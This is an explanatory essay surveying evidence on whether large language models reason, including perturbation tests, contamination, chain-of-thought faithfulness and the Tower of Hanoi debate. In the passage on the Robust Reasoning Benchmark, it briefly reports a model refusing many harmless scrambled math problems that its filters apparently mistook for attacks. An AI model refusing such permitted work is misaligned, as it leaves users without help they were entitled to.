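# Whether Large Language Models Reason, and the Practice of Handing the Reasoning to Programs and Solvers

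## What the question asks, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Given a problem in mathematics or logic, a current model usually writes out a series of steps before its answer, and the steps read much like a person's reasoning. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether these steps are reasoning. A practice has also developed that relies less on the model's own steps. The model translates the problem into a program or a set of logical formulas, and other software works out the result.

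A word problem about wire illustrates most of the dispute over whether language models reason. Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. How many pieces does she get? Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave this problem to two sizes of PaLM, a Google language model. The larger model wrote that 4 feet is 4 × 12 = 48 inches and that 48 / 6 = 8, so Tracy has 8 pieces. The smaller model wrote that Tracy cut the wire into 6-inch pieces and so had 4 × 6 = 24 pieces. Both answers are fluent and their arithmetic is correct, but the smaller model set up the problem wrongly by multiplying feet by inches.

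Writing the right steps isn't enough to show that a model reasoned, because a student who had memorized the solution to a very similar problem would write them too. We therefore need to ask what other evidence would support the natural description of the two models, that the larger one reasoned its way to 8 while the smaller one only imitated reasoning.

As a working definition, to reason is to reach a conclusion through steps that follow from one another. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay on the state of the debate in 2026, uses much the same definition. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveyed existing definitions and found that most come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. Researchers use the word loosely, though, and one survey of the field also includes informal reasoning based on intuition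 and experience. Under the working definition, a reader can check from the text whether the steps follow from one another, but checking whether the model reached its conclusion through those steps requires knowing what happened in the network as it generated the text.

### How the text comes about

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get most of the probability. The software around the network picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again. This repeats until the answer is complete. Nearly all current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a design in which each token starts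 as a list of numbers and successive layers revise those numbers based on the other tokens in the context. This lets the network connect "it" with the right noun several words back.

The network therefore produced the 8 in Tracy's answer by the same operation as the name "Tracy". It has no separate mode for arguments. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for every later token. The larger PaLM had "48 inches" in its input when it divided by 6, and the smaller model's bad start was likewise part of the input for the rest of its answer.

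Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights to reduce its errors in predicting the next token, often over trillions of words. Posttraining then adapts the model to conversation, using sample exchanges and human rankings of responses. Some critics infer from the pretraining objective alone that the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The critics overlook posttraining and mistake the training objective for a full description of what the model does.

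Højer makes a more careful version of the sceptical argument. Mathematically, a language model is a function from a context to a probability distribution over next tokens (a "Markov kernel"), and its training fits that function to regularities in text. Nothing in the training enforces logical relations, so any consistency the model shows is a statistical product of its data. The argument is right that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, but it is less persuasive as a proof that reasoning is absent, because it doesn't specify how the network computes its probabilities. One way to predict well what follows "48 / 6 =" is to divide. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given network does this or uses a method that needs less computation and usually gives the same answer.

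### Written steps, and training that rewards answers

Around 2020 researchers found that a large enough model could do a new task after being given a few examples in the prompt, the text it receives as input. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the examples change only the context from which the model predicts, not its parameters. The examples usually paired a question with a bare answer, so the model answered without writing out steps, and the method worked badly on problems that needed several.

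Wei and colleagues added worked steps to the examples. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. When the example, a problem about tennis balls, gave only the answer, the model replied 27. When the example included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Such intermediate steps in ordinary language are called a *chain of thought*. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, eight worked examples raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models gained nothing or got worse, because they wrote fluent chains that made no sense. Researchers soon found that large models needed no examples, only an instruction to think step by step.

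Those scores are now out of date, but the control experiments still matter because they test whether the steps contributed to the answer. The steps might have helped only because extra tokens allow extra computation, so Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, as many as there were characters in the required equation. Or the examples might only have helped the models recall relevant knowledge, so they had models write the steps after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than no steps at all. Writing only the equation helped with easy problems but hardly at all on GSM8K. For these models, prompted this way, both the content of the steps and their position affected the answer. The team also read 50 chains that had led another model, LaMDA, to correct answers, and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right number by coincidence. They still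 left open whether the network was "reasoning".

The next development was to train for the steps. A *reasoning model* is a language model with further training, mostly by rewarding correct final answers, that leads it to write a long chain of thought first. OpenAI's o1 opened the line in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In its purest form, a model with the name R1-Zero, the recipe goes as follows. The model writes 16 responses to a question whose answer is known. A simple rule gives each response a reward for a correct final answer (for programming problems, for code that passes a set of tests) and another for putting its reasoning between the prescribed markers. Each response then gets a score relative to its group:

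Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The correct responses then score about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. An update to the weights makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. Each score applies to the whole response, so a chain of reasoning that makes a mistake and corrects it scores the same as one that goes straight to the answer.

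DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the company combined several sampled answers to each problem. Over the same period, the responses grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Nobody had written these behaviors into the training. The responses also switched between English and Chinese. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

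This training makes reasoning models strong because it selects for text that ends in right answers. But as *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) points out, it typically includes no reward for steps that faithfully show how the model reached those answers. This explains much of the suspicion about the models' chains of thought.

### Four questions that go by one name

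Hardly anyone now disputes the results that language models have achieved. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. People still argue about whether models reason, partly because they are asking at least four different questions. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

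A model's answer should stay the same when a problem changes in ways that do not affect its logic. If Tracy becomes Tom and the wire becomes ribbon, there are still 8 pieces. Højer states this requirement formally. Let κ(· | x) be the model's distribution over continuations of a problem x, and let t be any change that preserves the problem's logic. Then the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be no more than some small ε, where the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A companion condition is that, given premises from which y follows by a rule of inference, the model should produce y with probability at least 1 − δ. The evidence comes from perturbation tests, which make logic-preserving changes to problems and measure the effect on accuracy.

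Psychologists learned the value of such controls from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. When Oskar Pfungst kept Hans from seeing the questioner, the horse could no longer answer, because he had been reading faces. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and gives a modern counterpart, an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them when the experimenters removed the diagrams. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count success that disappears when the problem is varied slightly as a kind of failure, alongside wrong answers. However, a model may fail on a reworded problem for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and stable answers do not prove that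 it has that ability.

*Execution* is the ability to carry out a procedure, such as applying the rules of long division to a forty-digit number without a mistake. It is different from being able to state the rules. To test it, an experimenter gradually lengthens a task with a known procedure and has a program check each step. Failure is hard to interpret, since people also lose their place in long calculations and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Success doesn't prove much about reasoning either, since pocket calculators also carry out procedures reliably. But execution matters in its own right, and Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that one wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it.

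A chain has *trace faithfulness* if its written steps reflect the process that produced the answer. The text alone cannot establish this, so experimenters have to intervene. They delete or corrupt steps and check whether the answer changes, or they add a hint to the problem and check whether the chain mentions it. They can also look inside the network, though Millière and Buckner warn that finding a piece of information in the network's activity shows only that it is present. To show that the model uses it, experimenters have to alter it and see the output change. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of their reasoning models, so outsiders do much of this work on open models, which are often smaller.

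Does the model reach its conclusion because the reasons support it? Even if a chain of thought records the process faithfully, each thought might merely call up the next, as "salt" calls up "pepper". On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, a person who infers must *take* the premises to support the conclusion. People disagree about what counts as evidence for this. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) discuss the account in *How LLMs Might Think*. They look at what it takes to change a transition between thoughts, and conclude that models, if they think at all, only associate. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reply in effect that the standard is too narrow, because models do many reasoning tasks without the symbolic reasoning that philosophers had in mind.

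People can also have some of the four without the others. A strong chess player may see the right move at once and find it again when the board is turned around, so the answer is stable, but then give a tidy explanation that is unfaithful because it had nothing to do with finding the move.

### What an interpreter or a solver guarantees

When a language model hands part of the work to other software, the main question becomes whether that software received the right input. An *interpreter*, such as Python's, runs a program exactly as written. A *solver* takes a set of constraints or premises and uses a procedure that logicians have shown to be sound to decide whether they can all be true together, or whether a given conclusion follows. Bugs aside, each gives the correct result for its input, but neither can check that the input represents the original problem. Python returns 8 for 4 * 12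 / 6 and 24 for 4 * 6. Both results are correct, but only the first answers the question about Tracy's wire. A solver has the same limitation, although it sometimes exposes a bad translation by accident. If someone forgets to convert the feet to inches and enters the constraint that a whole number of pieces times 6 equals 4, the solver will correctly report that no such number exists.

How much the guarantee helps depends on what kind of mistakes a model makes. Wei and colleagues had Python redo the arithmetic in the chains their models had written. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, this raised the score of a weak model, UL2, from 12.5% to 28.3%. The largest PaLM improved only from 56.9% to 58.6% on GSM8K, because its arithmetic was mostly right already. When the team sorted 45 wrong answers from the mid-sized PaLM, they attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to a missing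 step, and an interpreter would have corrected almost none of these.

A calculator of this sort only corrects the model's arithmetic. Later in 2022, researchers began having the model write the whole solution as a program, leaving all of the execution to software. The model's task then becomes *formalization*, the translation of the problem into code or logic. This removes one doubt about the written steps, whether they produced the answer, because the answer comes from running the program. It is still unclear how the model came to write that program and whether the program represents the problem correctly.

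## Whether answers survive changes that should not matter

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Changing Oliver to Sofia and the kiwis to plums doesn't affect the answer. Changing 44 to 31 makes the answer 31 + 58 + 62 = 151, but the steps are the same. Adding that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average leaves the answer at 190, because smaller kiwis still count. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave this last version to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta. Both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

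Perturbation tests make changes like these to many problems. A solver that gets 190 because it has worked out what to double and what to add should do about as well on the variants, since those relations are the same in all of them. If its accuracy falls, something that the change removed must have contributed to its earlier success, perhaps familiar wording or a memory of the answer. But a model that falls from 90% to 80% still solves most of the new problems, which it can't do just by remembering the old answers. The inference also fails if the fall is no larger than chance would produce, or if the new problems are harder than the old ones, and critics of these experiments have mostly argued one or the other.

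### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

The kiwi problem comes from a study of GSM8K, the word problems from the early chain-of-thought experiments. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have met its questions and answers in their training data. Such *contamination* lets a model score well by recall. To get around it, Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 new problems, and tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. They also wrote versions with extra conditions that do affect the answer, and versions with a clause that seems relevant but isn't. Seven of the 25 models scored as follows, in percent:

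| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant conditions | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

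Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The team suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were instead trying to reproduce steps from their training data. This claim spread widely. But GPT-4o's score fell by only a tenth of a point and o1-mini's rose, so the results with new numbers gave little reason to doubt the best models, even in 2024.

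They also gave less reason to doubt the others than it seemed, because a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model can solve 87% of such problems in the long run, the standard error of its score on 100 of them is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 100), or about 3.4 percentage points, so it could easily score anywhere from 80% to 94%. The statistical test in the original paper treated the score on the 100 old questions as exact. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the comparison involves two samples and both are uncertain. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge in an appendix that, on those assumptions, the drops they reported are not statistically significant.

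Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, went further and reran 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. For each model they fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + u(template)

where Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one, and u(template) allows for some templates being harder than others. The coefficient β₁ is then the effect of the rewriting itself. By resampling the templates 2,000 times, they checked how far this effect depended on the particular questions. It was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models, even before any correction for having run 20 tests.

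They also found that the rewritten problems contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the original team had concluded. To account for this, they added a term for each problem's total "digit load", γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers n in its text, so that every extra digit adds one. With that term included, the effect of the rewriting was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2 showed no significant effect when it wrote a Python function and left the sums to the interpreter, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. Another dataset, GSM-HARD, tests for this weakness by using much larger numbers. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were reproducing learned patterns.

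With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In the original study, 21 of the 25 models scored better on the old questions than they typically did on the new ones, which suggests that the drop was real. But all the models answered the same 100 old questions, so if those were slightly easier than the new ones, for instance because their numbers were smaller, nearly every model would have shown a drop. The change of numbers is therefore weak evidence that the smaller models relied on memory.

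Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant-clause results, and sampling error cannot explain those. Adding such a clause cut Phi-3-mini's score from 80.7% to 18.0%, and even o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The extra length does not explain o1-preview's drop either, since it scored 94.0% on problems with two extra conditions that it had to use. The models seem to have learned to treat every number in a school problem as relevant. In one item, Liam buys school supplies for $291, with an added clause about prices being 10% lower last year. Asked what he should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. It calculated correctly but set up the wrong problem, as the smaller PaLM did with Tracy's wire.

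Some of these clauses are more ambiguous than the one about the small kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, because the donation doesn't change the prices. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might also wonder why the question mentions the donation, and some of the drop probably reflects doubt about what the question means, though it is hard to explain the kiwi errors that way.

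### Renamed blocks and improbable answers

If a model relies on the content of a problem, replacing all of that content should lower its accuracy more than adding a clause does. Blocks World is an old puzzle from AI research in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A solution is a list of moves, and a short program can check whether it works. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues included the puzzle in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, along with a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. The disguised version has the same rules and solutions, but its vocabulary is replaced with misleading words or, in a harsher form, with random strings.

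In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems, but only one of the 600 when names were replaced with misleading words and none when they were replaced with random strings. *PlanBench* reports slightly higher counts for GPT-4 on the disguised problems, 26 and 12 out of 600, both below 5%. The researchers concluded that what looked like planning was more likely pattern matching, since reasoning should survive a change of names.

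In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview. The best ordinary language model in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) had solved 62.6% of the plain problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. On a second puzzle, about delivering packages, its score fell from 94% to 52% when the researchers disguised the words. Training for long chains of thought greatly raised scores on both plain and disguised problems but did not close the gap between them.

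The 37.3% matters too, though people usually cite the gap. The plans run to as many as 16 steps, and a model cannot produce a correct one about random strings by remembering how people talk about blocks. It must have been applying the rules in the prompt at least some of the time. The gap may exist because o1-preview often relied on its knowledge of blocks instead of the rules, or because it used the rules in both versions but lost track of them more often when the names had no meaning. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solves every version almost instantly. This confirms that the problems are logically the same, but not that they are equally easy for a reader who uses the names to keep track. A comparison with people would help, but the group gave its human participants, most of whom succeeded, the ordinary version.

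Thomas McCoy and colleagues proposed a general account of such effects in *Embers of Autoregression*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Because language models learn by predicting text, the team expected them to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where its probability should make no difference. For example, a person with the key to a cipher can decode a dull sentence and a bizarre one equally well, because the cipher alone determines the right output. The team found that the probability of the text strongly affected the models' accuracy. This would also help explain why familiar words matter in Blocks World, since a plan made of random strings is very improbable text.

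### Alice's brother

The objection that variants contain harder arithmetic doesn't apply to the following problem, in which no number exceeds seven. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked many models this question with four different pairs of numbers. They repeated each combination of number pair and prompt style at least 30 times to average out random variation in the replies.

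GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 averaged between 48% and 59% over the four versions. The other conventional models stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. The team then kept the description of the family and changed only the question. Models that had failed almost completely were mostly right when asked for the total number of girls, which is also M + 1. They also did well when asked how many siblings Alice has or how many brothers her sister has. So they could add, and they knew that Alice was a girl. If the difficulty were in taking the brother's point of view, scores should have been lower by about the same amount for all four pairs of numbers.

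This is better evidence of dependence on surface detail than the results of changing the numbers in GSM8K problems, although it comes from a few templates with four to six pairs of numbers each, a range the team acknowledges is narrow. Reasoning models did much better on average, but their results were uneven. In a version about male and female friends, the largest conventional models scored below 20% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8%, although R1 solves 97.3% of MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. One smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% and varied only slightly between versions. The study includes no model released after 2025, so we can't tell from it whether current models still have the weakness.

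The study also shows how difficult it is to keep a test free of contamination. The team published the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and answered it almost perfectly, but did badly on an unpublished version in which both Alice and her brother Bob have siblings. The team suspects that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still failed on the unpublished one. The experiment shows that contamination can produce Claude's pattern of scores, but not that it did, and one month is a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data.

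The paper notes that a leak cannot be ruled out when o1-preview does well, and nobody outside OpenAI could rule one out. A critic can therefore also attribute any good score on a public test to memory. That argument fails when a model solves a problem whose solution nobody had yet published.

### Missing answers and scrambled text

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler check on memory, which is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". For example, if the question is which planet is closest to the Sun and the options are Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth, replacing "Mercury" makes "None of the other answers" correct. A model that has only learned to associate the question with "Mercury" will no longer find that answer among the options. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made this change and found that the accuracy of 16 models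 fell by between 10% and 93%. Several large and widely used models did worse than chance.

With four options, random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so models that scored below chance must have been avoiding the correct answer, "none of the above." Some of that may be good test-taking, since "none of the above" is rarely the answer in real exams. The new question is also harder for anyone who knows the subject imperfectly. Someone who finds Mercury the most plausible of four planets will get the original question right, but when "none of the above" replaces Mercury, they need to be sure that the other three are wrong. A low score can therefore reflect uncertain knowledge as well as reliance on memory.

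The models in the study did slightly better on a private set of questions than on MMLU, a public set covering many academic subjects, so they hadn't gained much from having seen MMLU. But the change hurt them more on MMLU, which suggests some contamination. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made almost no difference, though it would probably have hurt models that relied on memorized wording. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but recent models trained for reasoning had much smaller drops.

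The tests described so far mostly used models from 2024 or early 2025. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models on AIME competition problems, changing how the text was presented in 13 ways but leaving the mathematics unchanged. Some changes were to the wording, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives or replacing words with their opposites and supplying a key. Others reversed the words, interleaved the text with that of a second problem, or wrote it into a grid along a winding path. The prompt explained exactly how to recover the original, except with "not not", which needs no decoding. McCoy's team had asked models only to decode a text, but this test also requires them to solve the problem it contains.

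GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, which the researchers suspect its safety filters mistook for attacks. These refusals are failures, but not reasoning failures, and an average score alone doesn't distinguish between the two. The open models did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Nemotron-7B losing 53% and Qwen3-30B losing 47%.

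All eight models handled the changes of wording fairly well. The open models had trouble when the scrambling broke words into single characters, and on some of these versions their accuracy fell to zero. Models read tokens rather than letters, so text that alternates the letters of two problems is much further from their usual input than from that of a person with pen and paper. Decoding it also uses up part of the 32,000 tokens allowed for each response, and the team counted unfinished responses as wrong. These results show that open models are bad at unscrambling text, but they are weak evidence about whether the models can follow an argument once they have it. The layout affected even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 99% on 2024 problems when the text wound back and forth along rows and 65% when the same text wound up and down columns.

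To test models without the decoding step, the same team put several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. Measurements inside some of these models showed that part of their attention (the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens) still went to the earlier problems while they worked on the last one. The commercial models were less affected.

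### Riddles without the trick

Failing to change an answer when the question calls for it is as much a sign of recall as changing it over details that should not matter. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, and the answer is just that Monday follows Sunday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people.

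The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly, while the people answered 50.5% and 80.5%. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it had a trick when it had none. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%, so large, recent models can have this weakness too. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

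This study is more convincing than most because it measured memory directly. The team gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. For every standard deviation of closer recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the real riddle and fell by 24% on the altered one. General ability could explain the rise, but not why knowing the original made the altered riddle, which was simpler, harder to solve.

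The paper argues that the models aren't checking whether this question contains a trick, in response to the objection that they are sensible to expect one because almost everything that looks like a riddle does. "How is this possible?" is an odd thing to ask about a cowboy who stays the night and leaves the next day, and it invites a search for hidden meaning, but the human participants read the same words and mostly resisted. A more serious limitation is that the models answered without an extended chain of thought and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The experiment therefore shows what GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do when they answer at once, but not whether they would notice that there is no trick if they worked through the problem first.

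### People who make the same mistakes

People looked flexible in the riddle study, but details that should not matter throw them off on other problems. People who can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often still judge 798 to be odd. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) mentions this finding in support of a general reply to perturbation tests. Critics who conclude from such errors that a model isn't reasoning usually assume that people wouldn't make them, and Studdiford and Lupyan tested that assumption.

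In one study, 142 people and 46 language models answered short everyday problems with two possible answers. If the soup is on the stove when Ali turns the stove on, the soup gets warmer, and nearly everyone gets this right, including the models. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, and both people and models often get this wrong. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, but people were right about problems of this kind only 58% of the time, compared with 64% when a distant city replaced the painting. The people averaged 71% overall. Their accuracy on the different kinds of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with that of gemma-4-12b, a small Google model. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, and defended them.

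Similar errors could still have different causes. The researchers cannot alter neurons in people, but they could in the models, where they identified some neurons that responded to a problem's content and others that responded to its structure. When they disturbed these neurons, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for making the models' answers resemble human ones. They conclude that people, too, probably do much of their everyday reasoning by matching patterns.

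If they are right, a failed perturbation test shows how a system arrives at its answers, but not that it doesn't reason, unless we are prepared to say that most people don't reason either. But the reply concerns everyday judgments about soup and paintings, and doesn't excuse a model that solves competition mathematics and then miscounts Alice's friends. People also do poorly on these problems, and nobody suggests trusting them to do long calculations unaided. The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above the human participants, and their errors were less like human errors than those of some weaker models.

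## Whether models can carry out long procedures they can state

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player has to bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Programming courses use it to teach recursion, because the solution is so short. To move 15 disks, move the top 14 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the 14 onto it. Moving 14 disks works the same way with 13, and so on down to one. In Python:

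```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print(n, source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the program prints 32,767 moves for 15 disks. A language model that writes out the moves itself needs about 10 tokens per move, or about 328,000 in total, but the models in the best-known experiment with this puzzle could write at most 64,000. Even without that limit, a model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, has a 0.9999^32,767 chance of making no mistakes, or about 4%.

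A model may therefore state a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out. In 2025 researchers argued over whether this had happened in a widely reported experiment at Apple, and over what one could conclude about reasoning if it had.

### Puzzles that grow one disk at a time

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, turned to puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics tests. Models had scored lower on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had scored higher, which made the team suspect that the 2024 questions had leaked into training data. With puzzles they could also raise the difficulty in small steps under fixed rules, and have a simulator check every move. They chose four:

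| Puzzle | Task at size n | Length of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to the third peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, only sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own is there | Grows roughly in line with n; 11 crossings for n = 3 |
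| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in line with n |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with its standard counterpart, V3. The models in each pair differ mainly in their training for long chains of thought. The team also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 responses for each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens each. A response counted as correct if it reached the goal using only legal moves, even by a roundabout route.

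The standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with 8 disks and almost none with 9. The pattern across the three sizes was the same when the team gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens, which let the standard models use their leftover tokens for more attempts.

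Two more findings made the paper famous. First, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter again near the size at which the models stopped succeeding, although most were far below the length limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The team interpreted this as a basic limit on how far these models can use extra thinking. Second, the team extracted the solutions that Claude tried within its chains of thought. In small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. In medium-sized puzzles, the correct solutions came late, and with 8 disks or more it hardly ever found one.

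Shojaee and colleagues also tested execution most directly by adding pseudocode for solving the puzzle to the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The team found this surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one. For the Tower of Hanoi, the natural explanation is that the models already knew the procedure, so being told it did not help, and their errors came in carrying it out.

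The Checker Jumping half of this experiment is less informative than it looks. Its pseudocode describes a search that tries every piece in turn and backs out of dead ends, rather than specifying the right moves. To follow it faithfully, a model has to write out or keep track of many failed attempts, which may be more work than looking for a clever solution. Later researchers ran a fairer test by supplying a rule that always gives a correct next move.

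### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published that June, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that the longest answers exceed the token limit. At 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits, but one for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and doesn't. The original experiment went well beyond 12 disks, so every model was certain to score zero on the largest puzzles, however well it reasoned. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) makes the same calculation with 8 tokens per move and adds that the chain of thought, often 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, counts toward the same limit.

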